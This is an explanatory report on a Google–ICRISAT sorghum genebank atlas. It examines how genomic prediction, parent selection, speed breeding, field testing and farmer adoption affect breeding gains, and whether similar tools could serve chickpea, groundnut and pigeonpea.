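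A later three-year project in rice, described in *From gene banks to farmer's fields*, used genomic prediction to pick promising parents from more than 3,000 genebank accessions with public DNA data. The researchers tested them on smallholder farms, where conditions are harder to control than at a research station. The paper reports prediction accuracies in the same range as studies at research stations. ICRISAT has also used the method. In *Performance of multi-trait and single-trait genomic selection*, Habyarimana, Chavan and colleagues (2025) used it to predict iron and zinc levels in sorghum grain, comparing models that predict one trait with models that predict several together.

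A model can only rank accessions with DNA data. Since the atlas will cover only a sample of ICRISAT's collection, tens of thousands of accessions could remain unranked. A cheap marker test could extend the predictions to them. Kumar and colleagues' 2,421-marker test might work, but they designed it mainly for American breeders, and it could miss much of what distinguishes African and Indian landraces.

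### The two best parents may not make the best cross

Suppose ten genes affect yield. A line with none of the good versions yields 4.0 t/ha, and each good version adds 0.2. Line A has good versions of genes 1 to 7 and yields 5.4. Line B also yields 5.4, with good versions of genes 1 to 6 and gene 8. Line C yields only 5.0, but its five good versions include those of genes 8, 9 and 10, which A lacks.

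A and B are the two best lines, but they are nearly the same. The best offspring they can produce has eight good versions and yields 5.6. Crossing A with C can produce a line with all ten, which yields 6.0. But A and C differ at eight genes, so if plants inherit the genes independently, only one inbred offspring in 256 will have every good version. The average offspring of A and C will also yield less than that of A and B (5.2 against 5.4).

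Schnell and Utz proposed a formula for this trade-off in 1975, as *Optimization of crossing strategy based on the usefulness criterion in interpopulation crosses* recounts. The usefulness of a cross is

U = mean + i × h × s.

The mean is the average genetic value of the offspring. If the effects of genes add up, it is the average of the two parents. The selection intensity, i, is how far the selected offspring are above the family average, measured in standard deviations. It is 1.40 if the breeder keeps the best 20%, 2.06 for the best 5% and 2.67 for the best 1%. The accuracy, h, is the correlation between the values the breeder selects on and the true genetic values. In a field trial, it is the square root of heritability, the share of the measured differences that is genetic. The spread, s, is the standard deviation of the offspring's true genetic values.

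Take two invented crosses and a breeder who keeps the best 5% with an accuracy of 0.7. The first cross has a mean of 5.0 t/ha and a spread of 0.2, and the second has a mean of 4.8 and a spread of 0.5:

U₁ = 5.0 + 2.06 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 5.29

U₂ = 4.8 + 2.06 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 5.52

The second cross is better by 0.23 t/ha, although its average offspring is worse. But this requires the breeder to recognise the good offspring, and if accuracy fell below about 0.32, the first cross would be better. For comparison, Charles's heritability estimates for grain yield imply an h of 0.43–0.60 with one plot per line and 0.73–0.82 with four.

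A breeder can estimate the spread before making a cross by combining the marker effects with recombination rates, or how often parents pass on neighbouring stretches of DNA separately. Suppose the parents differ at two genes, and each gene raises or lowers a line's yield by 0.1 t/ha relative to the family average, depending on the allele. If the genes are on different chromosomes, the spread among inbred offspring is 0.14 t/ha. If they are close enough to separate only 10% of the time, the spread depends on how the parents carry the good alleles. When one parent has both, most offspring get both or neither, and the spread rises to 0.19 t/ha. When each parent has one, most offspring get exactly one, and the spread falls to 0.06 t/ha. Two crosses with the same parental yields and the same number of genetic differences can therefore have quite different prospects.

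Wang, Feldmann and Runcie (2024), in *Why usefulness is rarely useful*, tested how much breeders would gain by using the formula, in simulations based on the DNA of 1,007 strawberry plants. They simulated traits affected by 4 to 1,024 genes and chose ten crosses from all 506,521 possible pairs, either by predicted mean or by predicted usefulness. Choosing by usefulness was never worse on average, but it was clearly better only when few genes affected the trait, heritability was moderate or high, and the breeder kept the best 1% of offspring.

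One reason is that the crosses differed much more in their means than in their spreads, so the same crosses usually ranked highest with or without the spread. The spread is also harder to predict, with a correlation between predicted and true values of 0.3–0.8, compared with 0.7–0.9 for the mean. Strawberries, unlike inbred sorghum, rarely breed true, but Wang's team cites earlier work on inbred crops that also found little benefit.

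These results suggest that a simple ranking by predicted mean would capture most of the benefit for breeders who cross one good line with another. Genebank crosses could be different because the parents are so unequal. Suppose that an elite line yields 5.0 t/ha, a landrace yields 2.0, and the spread among their offspring is 0.8. With the same i and h as before,

U = 3.5 + 2.06 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 4.65,

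so even the selected offspring would yield less than the elite parent. If the breeder first crosses the offspring back to the elite line, the mean rises to 4.25 while the spread falls only to about 0.69 (assuming that the genes are independent). The usefulness is then about 5.25, which beats the elite line.

Breeders use backcrosses as well as simple crosses. In *Evaluating and Predicting the Performance of Sorghum Lines*, Crozier, Winans and colleagues (2024) studied 18 families made by crossing an elite line with an unadapted accession, then crossing the offspring back to the elite line. An atlas that scored only simple pairs would rate many landraces as poor parents even though they might be valuable after a backcross.

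The sums are also valid only if gene effects add up, which is not true of hybrids. The hybrids that Sapkota and colleagues grew yielded on average 40% more grain than the mean of their parents. For hybrid seed, the atlas would need a model that accounts for how the two parents' alleles interact.

### Does deep learning beat linear models?

A linear model gives each marker one effect and adds the effects up. A neural network can also learn that an allele helps only in combination with another, or only in hot weather. But a network has many more parameters, and most crop trials have only a few hundred plants to estimate them from. Breeders choosing parents also care most about additive effects, since crossing tends to break up favourable combinations of alleles.

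In recent sorghum tests, Charles and colleagues compared six linear models with different kinds of shrinkage. No two differed by as much as 0.01 in average correlation for any trait and environment. Fine-tuning a linear model therefore improves predictions little, but the tests didn't include a neural network, so it's still unclear whether one would do better.

The case for deep learning is stronger where there are other data besides DNA. Abbai, Schnurbusch and colleagues, in the preprint *Future-Ready Crops* (2025), cite a network that predicted traits in wheat, maize and tomato more accurately when its developers added other molecular data. They also cite a review of networks that combine several types of data to predict yield in soybean, maize, barley and wheat. But the first network improved because of the added data, which might also have improved a linear model. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy-Based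 Phenomics Data Can Improve Genomic Prediction* also reports a benefit in sorghum hybrid trials from adding measurements of how samples reflect near-infrared light.

Another option is to average several models, as *Toward a General Framework for AI‑Enabled Prediction in Crop Improvement* (2025) recommends. The argument rests on an exact result:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the predictions.

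If a line's true yield is 5.0 and two models predict 4.6 and 5.2, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average of the two predictions is 4.9, and its squared error is 0.01, which equals 0.10 minus the predictions' variance of 0.09. Averaging helps most when models disagree, so it would make sense to combine a linear model with a network that makes different mistakes. Combining six similar linear models would probably add little.

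On this evidence, the atlas partners should start with a linear model and use a neural network only if it makes better predictions for sorghum plants left out of training.

### Do harmful-mutation scores improve prediction?

Genomic prediction normally treats all markers alike at the start. If a model could predict which variants are likely to be harmful, genomic prediction could give those variants more weight. This would be the most direct way for the atlas to use the variant scores from DNA and protein models.

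Johansen and colleagues built on an approach that Valluru and colleagues (2019) tried in 229 diverse biomass sorghums. Valluru's team classed about a third of the protein-altering DNA changes as probably harmful. Plants with more of these mutations tended to be shorter and have less biomass, and the mutations alone accounted for about half of the genetic variation in traits.

Yet adding them to a model that already had the other markers improved it only slightly. The heritable variation it explained rose by 7.6% for biomass and by an average of 3.1% for height, but did not rise for starch content or for leaf area relative to weight. The two findings are compatible because ordinary markers in the same block of DNA as a harmful mutation already carry most of the information about it. *The fate of deleterious variants in a barley genomic prediction population* (2018) suggests that the same happens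 in barley.

Johansen's team used a newer method on the Sorghum Association Panel. They scored mutations with ESM2, a language model trained on proteins from many species, and divided the mutations into ten groups from most harmful to most beneficial. They then extended the usual model in two ways. In one version, they counted how many of a group's mutations each plant had and used the count as an extra predictor. In the other, they allowed the group's mutations to have larger or smaller effects than the rest of the genome.

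The estimated share of beneficial mutations rose from zero in the groups that ESM2 scored as most harmful to 6% in the group it scored highest, so the scores were informative. But a breeder who picked variants from the top group would still mostly pick ones that don't help.

Neither version improved predictions consistently. The best results included an 8% gain in accuracy for grain protein and a 7% gain for grain yield, which would raise the correlation for yield from 0.34 to about 0.36. With 12 traits, ten groups and two versions of the model, there were up to 240 combinations, and 11 were significant at the 5% level on both of the team's statistical tests. Chance alone would produce about 12 significant results on one test, and fewer on both. Some of the 11 had much stronger support than that threshold requires, but others could be flukes, and the team says the results need repeating in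 other plants.

The results for individual traits were also odd. The strongest link was between the grain's fat content and mutations that ESM2 rated as neutral. Plants with more of the most harmful mutations were taller and had longer heads, whereas Valluru's team had found that plants with a greater number of harmful mutations were shorter. The results may disagree because the two teams studied different plants and Johansen's team corrected for ancestry.

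The scores should have helped here, because the training data lacked a whole genetic cluster and ordinary markers transfer badly between clusters. However, the team could use only about 10% of the variants in protein-coding DNA, those for which comparison with maize and a wild relative of sugar cane showed the original letter. The team also didn't score regulatory DNA, so a fuller set of scores might do better.

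Results in other crops are mixed too. *Multifactor Analysis of a Genome-Wide Selection System in Brassica napus L* compares two ways of predicting traits in 199 rapeseed varieties, one using harmful mutations and the other using random markers. Using harmful mutations raised accuracy by 1.4%, 1.4% and 13.4% for three traits and lowered it by 1.4% and 3.2% for two others. The most encouraging results are from maize. Two studies that Johansen and colleagues cite found that scores based on conservation between species improved predictions of grain yield.

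So far, harmful-mutation scores seem to add a little to genomic prediction in sorghum. They might help more with rare variants, but none of these studies tested that separately.

### ICRISAT's case for combining biology and prediction

Abbai, Schnurbusch and colleagues, from ICRISAT and its German and Australian partners, are more optimistic about adding biological knowledge to prediction models. They published their roadmap, *Biology-driven genebank pangenetics meet AI-powered predictions to transform crop breeding*, in *Molecular Plant* in 2026. They use "pangenetics" to mean the study of what the differences in a pangenome do in the plant.

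Under the plan, researchers would first use DNA to find duplicates in a genebank and pick a diverse set of accessions. Experiments on these would identify the genes and variants behind useful traits. From lines with the best variants, researchers would assemble a "dynamic modelling panel" for a particular environment and market. An AI model trained on the panel's DNA and traits, along with soil and weather data, would suggest which combinations of variants to aim for. Biologists would test the suggestions and use the results to improve the model.

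Drought tolerance in rice is the main example. Some breeders have selected directly for grain yield under drought and improved it by 1.9% a year. Others have worked on single traits, such as deeper roots, using the gene *DRO1*. Abbai and colleagues point out that the two groups have worked separately and ask whether a model that included the root gene would make selection for yield more effective.

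The paper does not test whether the atlas's gene data would improve breeders' predictions. It is a proposal, with no new model, cross or field trial. To support the claim that biological data improve predictions, it cites a study of wheat, maize and tomato. It does not discuss the results in sorghum, where using data on harmful mutations brought small and uneven gains. Knowing what a particular gene does may well be more useful than a general score for harm. To find out, researchers would need to fit models with and without the gene data to the same plants, then compare their predictions for plants not used to fit either model.

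ICRISAT has begun to assemble what such a test would need. Manish Pandey, one of the paper's authors, told IT-Online that the institute was working on large-scale genebank genomics, pangenomes and AI-assisted prediction for breeding. He did not say whether any of this was part of the atlas.

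## How much breeding time could the atlas save, and what would still be slow?

Google contrasts the atlas with traditional methods that can involve a decade of trial and error. That timescale is realistic. Sobhan Sajja, a senior scientist at ICRISAT, says in Down To Earth's *Crop breeding* (2026) that a variety takes 10 to 14 years to go from the first cross to large-scale cultivation. But breeders spend most of that time growing successive generations, testing them in the field and getting seed to farmers. They spend much less of it choosing parents, the step the atlas should improve.

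### From cross to farm

PYPS 2, a yellow-grained sorghum from the Indian state of Telangana, is a recent example. *Harnessing Sorghum Landraces to Breed High-Yielding, Grain Mold-Tolerant Cultivars With High Protein* describes how breeders crossed 11 landraces and selected among the offspring from 2010 to 2015. They worked in both the rainy and post-rainy seasons and kept at least 250 plants in every generation. They tested the best lines in several environments from 2016 to 2018, and the state released PYPS 2 in 2020.

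A typical timetable for a programme that grows two generations a year might look like this:

| Year | Work | Would better parent choice shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before year 1 | Test possible parents and choose between them | Yes, perhaps by several seasons |
| 1 | Make the cross and grow the first generation | No |
| 2–4 | Self-pollinate for about six generations to fix the lines | No |
| 5–6 | Compare the best lines in the breeder's own trials | Slightly, if there are fewer lines to test |
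| 7–9 | Enter the best few in official trials | No |
| 10 | Release the variety | No |
| 11–13 | Multiply the seed and get farmers to plant it | Only if farmers like the variety more |

Fixing the lines means making them breed true. The first generation of a cross has two different alleles wherever its parents differ. Each round of self-pollination halves the share of those places that are still mixed, to 50% after one round, 25% after two and 1.6% after six. Before then, the offspring of a plant the breeder picked can differ a lot from it. *Improving global food security through accelerated plant breeding* says that lines need at least six to eight generations to become stable enough for advanced trials.

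Official trials come next, and India's have three tiers, starting with an Initial Varietal Trial, according to Krishak Jagat's *Understanding Research and Evaluation system of improved crop variety release in India*. New sorghums must also show some tolerance of grain mould and of shoot fly, a pest that kills seedlings. Kumar, Ramya and colleagues (2022), in *India’s rainfed sorghum improvement*, compared 24 varieties from 1990 to 2020, and 16 had stalled in the official trials because they did not yield significantly more than the standard varieties.

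Other crops take about as long. *A unified global costing framework catalyzes strategic investment in rice breeding* reports 13 years from cross to product in an Indian rice programme and 15 years in Nepal's. *Research and developmental strategies to hasten the improvement of orphan crops* lists three to seven years for breeding, about four for testing and one to three for release.

Some programmes are faster without an atlas. Farmers Review Africa's *ICRISAT, partners develop world’s first three-way pearl millet hybrid* reports that ICRISAT and its partners began work on the hybrid, RHB 273, in 2019 and that India released it in January 2026. Testing at 30 sites and approval took more than half of those seven years. The breeding may have been quick because the team already had inbred lines to combine.

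### What better parents can change

Breeders do their trial and error in parallel. They make many crosses in the same season, test the offspring side by side and eventually discard about 99% of the material. Suppose 5 of 100 crosses produce useful lines. If the atlas helped a breeder get the same five from 20 crosses, the programme would need far fewer plots but just as many seasons. The breeder could use the spare plots to grow larger families or test lines in more places, which would probably lead to a better variety.

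The atlas could save years of work before the first cross. A breeder looking for a new source of drought tolerance might test ICRISAT's mini-core for two or three seasons, and then test similar accessions from the rest of the genebank. Good predictions could make one of these rounds unnecessary. They would save even more time if they stopped a programme from using a parent whose faults only become clear in its offspring. Breeders who cross their own elite lines would save little time, because they already know those lines well.

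Better parents can also give a programme a head start. Suppose they raise the average yield of the offspring by 0.1 t/ha in a programme that normally gains 0.05 t/ha a year. The next variety will take as long as usual to develop, but it will yield as much as one the programme would otherwise have produced two years later. Google's promise of better varieties "faster" could be true in this sense even if no breeding step gets shorter.

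### The breeder's equation

Breeders estimate their rate of progress with the formula

gain per year = i × r × s / L.

As in the usefulness formula, i is the selection intensity, r is the accuracy (called h there) and s is the spread. Here s is the standard deviation of breeding values (the genetic merit that plants pass on) among all the plants the breeder chooses from, not just those in one family. L is the length of the breeding cycle, in years, from making one set of crosses to crossing the best of the offspring.

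A breeder who keeps the best 10% of plants has an i of 1.755. With an accuracy of 0.6, a spread of 0.4 t/ha and a cycle of eight years, the gain is

1.755 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 8 = 0.053 t/ha a year.

Now suppose that the breeder uses genomic prediction to choose parents after less field testing. The accuracy falls to 0.5, but the cycle takes only four years:

1.755 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.088 t/ha a year.

The shorter cycle makes progress 67% faster, even though each round of selection is less accurate. That advantage would disappear only if accuracy fell below 0.3.

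Better parent choice would mainly affect s. If breeders used the atlas to choose parents whose offspring varied more, and s rose from 0.4 to 0.5 t/ha, the eight-year programme would gain 0.066 t/ha a year. It would match the four-year programme only if s reached 0.67 t/ha. Breeders might therefore benefit more from using the atlas to predict which young offspring to cross next than from using it to pick the original pair.

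L, the time from one round of crossing to the next, can be much shorter than the time a variety takes to reach farmers, because a breeder can cross promising young plants again years before their relatives finish official trials. A programme with a four-year cycle may improve its plants much faster than before and still take ten years to turn a cross into a released variety.

### More generations in a year

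Fixing the lines takes years mainly because plants need time to flower and set seed. Speed breeding shortens each generation by controlling light and temperature. At an agricultural university in Kashmir, rice that normally takes 130 to 140 days to harvest can set grain within 60 days, and researchers there have grown four generations in a year.

The best speed-breeding results are from wheat-like cereals and cool-season legumes, which flower sooner when days are long. *Faster, Smarter, Precise* reports that breeders can get four to seven generations of these crops a year by keeping the lights on for 22 hours a day. Sorghum flowers sooner when days are short, so it needs shorter days instead.

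ICRISAT tested this more than twenty years ago. Mahalakshmi (2001), in *Rapid Generation Advance in Photoperiod Sensitive Sorghums*, reports experiments in which seedlings got only eight hours of light a day for their first 35 days. These are the results for five of the 15 sorghums:

| Sorghum | Days to flowering, natural light | Days to flowering, short days |
|---|---|---|
| IS 34969 (Central African landrace) | 148 | 69 |
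| IS 33225 (Central African landrace) | 150 | 68 |
| E 36-1 (from Ethiopia) | 71 | 61 |
| M 35-1 (Indian post-rainy variety) | 71 | 67 |
| RS 610 (American hybrid) | 58 | 52 |

Short-day treatment would be especially useful for crossing landraces with modern lines, because the two plants have to flower at about the same time. In natural light, the landrace IS 34969 flowered 90 days after RS 610. If only the landrace got short days, the gap would be about 11 days, and a breeder could close it by sowing the landrace earlier.

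It helped Indian post-rainy sorghum much less, and it failed in hot weather. When the average temperature was above 28°C, plants either had not flowered after 100 days or produced sterile flowers. Glasshouses in Hyderabad would therefore need cooling, or breeding would have to pause in April and May.

Mahalakshmi expected that growing two generations a year instead of one would double the rate of genetic gain in post-rainy sorghum. This is too optimistic by the breeder's equation, because field trials still take as long as before. If six generations take three years instead of six, an eight-year cycle falls to five, and progress is 1.6 times as fast. *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs* uses the same figures for beans. A programme that already grows two generations a year would save less. Moving to four would cut the time for six generations from three years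 to one and a half.

Breeders may be able to grow four generations of sorghum a year. CGIAR's *ICRISAT’s Rapid-Ragi Breakthrough Promises Faster, Cost-Effective Finger Millet Breeding* (2025) describes a method ICRISAT has published for finger millet, another short-day cereal, that produces four to five generations a year instead of one or two. But Food Online's *ICRISAT And University Of Queensland Partner To Accelerate Climate-Resilient Crop Breeding* (2026) did not include sorghum in its list of crops for which the institute had rapid breeding protocols.

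Breeders can't avoid the problem by removing day-length sensitivity, because many African farmers depend on it. In Nigeria, sorghum flowers on about the same date whether farmers sow it early or late, and that date falls near the end of the rains. This is valuable where the start of the rains is unpredictable. When breeders cross a Nigerian landrace with a temperate line, the surest way to find out which offspring flower at the right time is to grow them in Nigeria.

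### Testing in enough places

A variety that does best in one place may do worse than others elsewhere. Breeders call this genotype-by-environment interaction. Kumar and colleagues grew their 24 varieties for three years at six research stations, two in each of three regions of Telangana. SPV 2579 had the highest grain yield in all three regions. PYPS 8 came second in two regions but tenth in the third. A breeder who had tested PYPS 8 only in the third region might well have dropped it.

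The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. If a breeder tests varieties in m places with k plots in each,

r² = G / (G + I/m + E/(m × k)).

G is the variance of the varieties' true average yields, I is the variance due to genotype-by-environment interaction, and E is the variance due to patchy soil and measurement errors. Suppose that G is 0.16 (which corresponds to a spread of 0.4 t/ha), I is also 0.16, and E is 0.32. Four plots in one place give

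r² = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.08) = 0.40,

an accuracy of 0.63. One plot in each of four places gives

r² = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.08) = 0.57,

an accuracy of 0.76, for the same number of plots. Even if the breeder could eliminate every error at the single site, the accuracy there would only reach 0.71.

These numbers are invented, but they help in judging what automated measurement can do. In *Why crop breeding is entering an era of collaboration with AI*, Koo argues for it on the grounds that a new variety can take more than a decade to develop and breeders spend much of this time on phenotyping, mostly by walking through fields and scoring plants by eye. Their scores are sometimes inconsistent between places and seasons. Cameras could make measurements cheaper and more uniform, and a breeder could use the savings to plant trials in more places.

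A field trial still takes a growing season, even in a project Ibrahim has described as "science at digital speed", because cameras can't make plants grow faster. Breeders also need several seasons of trials, since the weather changes from year to year. Automated measurement would save time mainly where slow data processing makes a breeder miss the next planting date. Otherwise it would improve selection accuracy (r) but leave the length of the breeding cycle (L) much the same.

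Around 2022, CGIAR scientists began testing a similar tool, a field robot from Mineral developed through a partnership with Google, including on forage crops in Colombia. Koo writes that some of the technologies CGIAR has tried were too expensive and others were difficult to adapt to local conditions. The drones and smartphones in the "digital brain" project should be cheaper. CGIAR has more than 150 field stations that could supply pictures. It expects the model to interpret data from thousands of trials, but the model has not yet done so, and the first step is to agree on common data standards.

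Dieng, Gardunia and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for estimating genetic gain in sub‐Saharan Africa and achieving improved gains*, report that some CGIAR programmes' old data are scattered across many spreadsheets in incompatible formats, with errors and sometimes no description of the trial. Anyone training a prediction model for the atlas on historical trials would face the same problems.

### Getting rid of unwanted landrace DNA

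A landrace with one valuable allele has thousands of other differences from a modern variety, and many of them will be unwelcome. Breeders remove most of the landrace's DNA by repeatedly backcrossing to the modern variety. Each backcross halves the landrace's average share of the DNA, from 50% in the first cross to 6.25% after three backcrosses, and adds a generation to the timetable.

DNA close to the valuable allele is much harder to remove. Suppose a resistance allele sits near another that spoils the grain, and the two separate only 2% of the time when a plant passes on its DNA. After six backcrosses, a breeder who has checked only for resistance will still have the bad allele 0.98^6, or 89%, of the time. With DNA markers on both sides of the resistance gene, the breeder can look for plants in which the two alleles have separated. Among 200 resistant plants, the chance of finding at least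 one is 1 − 0.98^200, or 98%.

ICRISAT's breeders already combine several of these methods. Mahalakshmi describes a programme that used markers and backcrossing to move "stay-green", a drought-related trait, into locally adapted sorghum, and short-day treatment to speed up the generations.

Here the atlas could save perhaps a generation or two. If several landraces carry the same resistance allele, one of them may already lack the harmful allele beside it, and a breeder who could see this in the atlas would choose that landrace. This would work only if the atlas included that landrace and somebody knew that the neighbouring allele was harmful.

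### How fast has sorghum improved?

The breeder's equation gives the gain that a programme should expect. To measure what it has achieved, researchers can grow old and new varieties side by side, or analyse many years of trial records. Kumar and colleagues did the former and also collected earlier estimates:

| Sorghum | Gain in grain yield (kg/ha a year) |
|---|---|
| Telangana study, varieties from 1990–2020 | 44.9 |
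| Indian rainy-season varieties, 1970–1980 | about 90 |
| Indian rainy-season varieties, after 1980 to 2009 | no significant gain |
| Indian rainy-season hybrids, 1970–2009 | 18.5 |
| Indian post-rainy hybrids and varieties, 1970–2009 | no significant gain |
| American hybrids and inbred lines | 8 |
| Argentine hybrids | 8.7 |

The Telangana figure is a yearly gain of 1.7% of the yield of CSV 15, the study's baseline variety, and is close to the 53 kg/ha in the worked example. The progress was uneven. PSV 1, released in 1990, yielded 2.58 t/ha in the trials, and CSV 15, released in 2005, yielded 2.64, so nearly all of the improvement came after 2005. Dieng and colleagues point out that the newest varieties also have an advantage in this kind of comparison because breeders selected them under recent conditions. Some of the gain must also reflect better defence against shoot fly and grain mould,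 which had become more common since the 1990s.

Yields on farms have risen much more slowly than yields in the trials. India's average sorghum yield rose from 969 kg/ha in 1990–91 to 1,210 kg/ha in 2020–21, or about 8 kg/ha a year. This average covers both seasons and the whole country, so it isn't directly comparable with trials in one state. Still, the varieties in Telangana averaged 3.46 t/ha on research stations, nearly three times the national yield. Closing even part of that gap with existing varieties would raise farm yields more than many years of faster breeding.

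Researchers disagree about why American sorghum yields have risen so little, and the reason affects how much the atlas could help. Kumar and colleagues blame a lack of genetic diversity in the breeding programme, which new landraces could help fix. According to UF/IFAS, Jasdeep Singh compared hundreds of millions of crop simulations with decades of field trials and concluded that modern hybrids are close to the limit of how much grain a given amount of water can produce. If he is right, better parents could still improve disease resistance or grain quality, but they wouldn't raise yields much in dry fields. The Telangana results suggest that India's sorghum still has room to improve.

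### Getting farmers to plant it

Few farmers may want a variety even if it passes every trial. In *Farm family effects of adopting improved and hybrid sorghum seed*, Smale, Assima and colleagues (2018) cite estimates that improved varieties covered only 3% of the sorghum area in Burkina Faso, 15% in Niger and 20% in Nigeria. Estimates for Mali ranged from 13% to around 30%.

One reason is that many of the improved varieties weren't much better. After the droughts of the 1970s and 1980s, breeders in the region brought in sorghum from abroad. These imports often lacked resistance to insects and grain mould, and farmers often preferred the grain of their own varieties. West African guinea sorghums have loose, open heads that suffer less from mould and birds, an advantage that a ranking based on yield potential could easily miss.

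Breeders in Mali did better when they bred new hybrids mainly from guinea sorghum. They released these hybrids from 2010. In farmers' own trials, the hybrids yielded 17–47% more than the local variety, and the best three averaged 30% more. The breeders made progress by choosing different parents, which supports the idea behind the atlas.

But few farmers were growing the hybrids a few years later. In a census of 2,430 sorghum-growing households in 58 Malian villages, Smale and colleagues found only 45 that grew them, or about 2%. All the villages were on the national programme's list of testing sites, so uptake elsewhere was probably lower. It was still early for hybrids, but older improved varieties had reached only about 22% of households, with rates in individual villages ranging from zero to 80%.

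Seed supply explains part of this. Malian farmers traditionally share sorghum seed, and many feel that everyone has a right to it. Sharing works for ordinary varieties, which farmers can resow. But hybrids don't breed true, so farmers should buy new seed every year, and Mali's sorghum growers have lacked the kind of organised supply that cotton and rice growers get through their cooperatives.

India has a larger formal system, and *High-yielding grain sorghum cultivars released in India for enhanced productivity* counts nearly 80 cultivars released there since the early 1960s. Yet the popular post-rainy varieties used for comparison in the 2016 to 2018 trials in *Genetic Dissection and Quantitative Trait Loci Mapping* still included M 35-1, which breeders selected directly from a landrace.

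Indian farmers look for more than grain yield, because many also feed the stalks to their animals. In the Telangana trials, SPV 2579 yielded 7% more grain than PYPS 2, but PYPS 2 yielded 18% more fodder. According to Kumar and colleagues, farmers had taken to PYPS 2 even before its release. Within Telangana, farmers around Palem and Nizamabad like yellow or reddish grain, while those around Adilabad and Tandur want white grain that makes good roti (flatbread). PYPS 8 had the second-highest grain yield in Adilabad and Tandur, but its grain is yellowish red.

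Ranking crosses by grain yield alone would therefore mislead many breeders. Ideally, the atlas would let them set their own weights for grain, fodder, colour and flowering time. Ibrahim has said the team is consulting farmers as well as breeders, which should help if it leads to more than a single ranking.

### The 2026 projects on faster breeding

ICRISAT had begun two other efforts to speed up its breeding before Google announced the atlas. One is a five-year project with CIMMYT, CGIAR's maize and wheat centre, launched in May 2026 with funding from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. NAAAN's *CIMMYT and ICRISAT Launch New Initiative to Fast-Track Climate-Resilient Crops* (2026) says the project will start with sorghum and groundnut in India and eastern Africa. The project combines AI-based prediction, genomic selection and speed breeding, and aims to double the rate of genetic gain and cut the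 breeding cycle by at least two years.

Whether those two targets are compatible depends on how long the breeding cycle takes now. Cutting an eight-year cycle to six makes progress only 1.33 times as fast. To double the rate, the partners would also have to raise i × r × s by half, for instance by improving accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9, which would be very hard. But if the cycle now takes four years, cutting it to two would double the rate, provided that accuracy didn't fall.

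The other effort is a partnership with the University of Queensland, which also takes part in the CIMMYT project. Under an agreement announced in March 2026, the university's centre for predictive breeding will help ICRISAT build genomic prediction into its breeding programmes, as a 2024 review had recommended. The partners still have to plan the move to rapid cycles of prediction and crossing, so the method was not yet routine at ICRISAT. A list of promising parents from the atlas is of limited use to a programme that can't quickly predict, grow and test their offspring.

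Food Online also reports that ICRISAT wants varieties with yield gains of 20–25%. That would take about 12 to 15 years at the Telangana rate of 1.7% a year, and six or seven at twice that rate.

So far these are all targets. The partners will know fairly soon whether breeding cycles have shortened, but a change in genetic gain takes longer to measure. Dieng and colleagues warn that estimates from only two to ten years of data can be inaccurate, because good and bad seasons look like genetic progress or decline. They recommend growing at least two unchanged varieties in the trials every year, so that researchers can separate the effect of the weather from genetic change. Even then, a five-year project may end before anyone can show that it has doubled the rate of genetic gain.

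The atlas partners could test their own work more quickly by comparing crosses based on the atlas's recommendations with crosses that experienced breeders choose without it. They could grow both sets of offspring in the same trials. With two generations a year, the first comparison of fixed lines could be ready in about five years.

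## Could the same tools work for chickpea, groundnut and pigeonpea?

Google DeepMind is funding a three-year postdoctoral fellowship at ICRISAT for work on chickpea, groundnut (peanut) and pigeonpea. The fellowship, based in India, is the company's first outside the UK, according to NDTV Profit. Coverage up to early December 2026 does not name a fellow.

Reports differ slightly on what the fellow should produce. NDTV Profit mentions "similar tools" to the sorghum atlas, which would help breeders choose crosses. Aryan describes tools to "map and characterise genomes", which might not include ranking parents. One researcher can't sequence and grow thousands of accessions of three crops in three years, so much of the work will depend on existing data.

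All three crops are legumes, and ICRISAT has about 50,000 accessions of them, more than it has of sorghum. Their genome data vary a lot:

| Crop | Chromosome pairs | Estimated genome size (million letters) | Reference genome (million letters) | Accessions in a large sequencing study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickpea | 8 | 738 | about 530 | 3,366 |
| Groundnut | 20 | about 2,700 | 2,572–2,625 | 521 |
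| Pigeonpea | 11 | 807–880 | 753 | 292 |

### Chickpea

Chickpea is the obvious place to start, because a team led from ICRISAT has already done much of what the sorghum partners are planning. The team sequenced 3,171 cultivated and 195 wild accessions, reading each position about 12 times on average (Varshney, Roorkiwal and colleagues, 2021, *A chickpea genetic variation map based on the sequencing of 3,366 genomes*). At that depth, about 9% of positions would get fewer than the eight reads that Morris's team required for sorghum.

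The team found 3.94 million single-letter variants in the cultivated plants and 19.57 million in the wild ones, although it sequenced 16 times as many cultivated plants. The wild plants belong to several species, which explains part of the difference. Chickpea also lost much of its diversity in a population decline that began around 10,000 years ago.

The team also had data on 16 traits in 2,980 cultivated lines, and linked 205 variants to 11 of those traits. It then found 24 haplotypes, which are sets of variants that plants inherit together, that were consistently associated with better performance. About 80% of breeding lines lacked superior haplotypes that were present in landraces. The team identified 56 lines that could supply them.

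It also proposed crosses using optimal contribution selection. This method favours parents with high predicted merit but limits how closely related they are, so that a breeding programme doesn't use up its diversity. The team gave extra weight to early maturity and large seeds. From 2,898 lines, which could form about 4.2 million pairs, it chose 274 parents for 325 crosses. Predicted seed weight rose by up to 23%. Breeders would need to grow the offspring to test that prediction, and heavier seeds may not raise yield if the plant produces fewer of them.

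The weak point for chickpea is its incomplete reference genome. *Genomic resources in plant breeding for sustainable agriculture* estimates that the first version, from the variety CDC Frontier, covered 73.8% of chickpea's DNA. A later version corrected the assembly but did not make it longer. The variant densities in *An Australian chickpea pan-genome provides insights into genome organization* (Garg, Barmukh and colleagues, 2025) imply that it is about 530 million letters long. Much of the missing DNA is probably repetitive, but some of it could be regulatory.

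Varshney's team added DNA from other plants to make a pangenome of 593 million letters. However, half of the sequence the team newly assembled from cultivated chickpeas is in pieces of about 2,600 letters or fewer. A model such as PlantCAD2 takes in 8,192 letters at a time, but these pieces would often end before the regulatory DNA around a gene.

Garg's team has since assembled the genomes of 15 leading Australian varieties and compared them with two reference genomes. The team found that 41% of gene families were missing from at least two of the 17 lines. After about 11 genomes, each extra one added few new families, so the team concluded that the 17 capture most of the diversity in cultivated chickpea. That conclusion seems too strong, because 15 of the 17 are modern varieties from one country. The team also found that the Australian varieties lack the best versions of several genes linked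 to drought tolerance, so breeders would have to bring those versions in from elsewhere.

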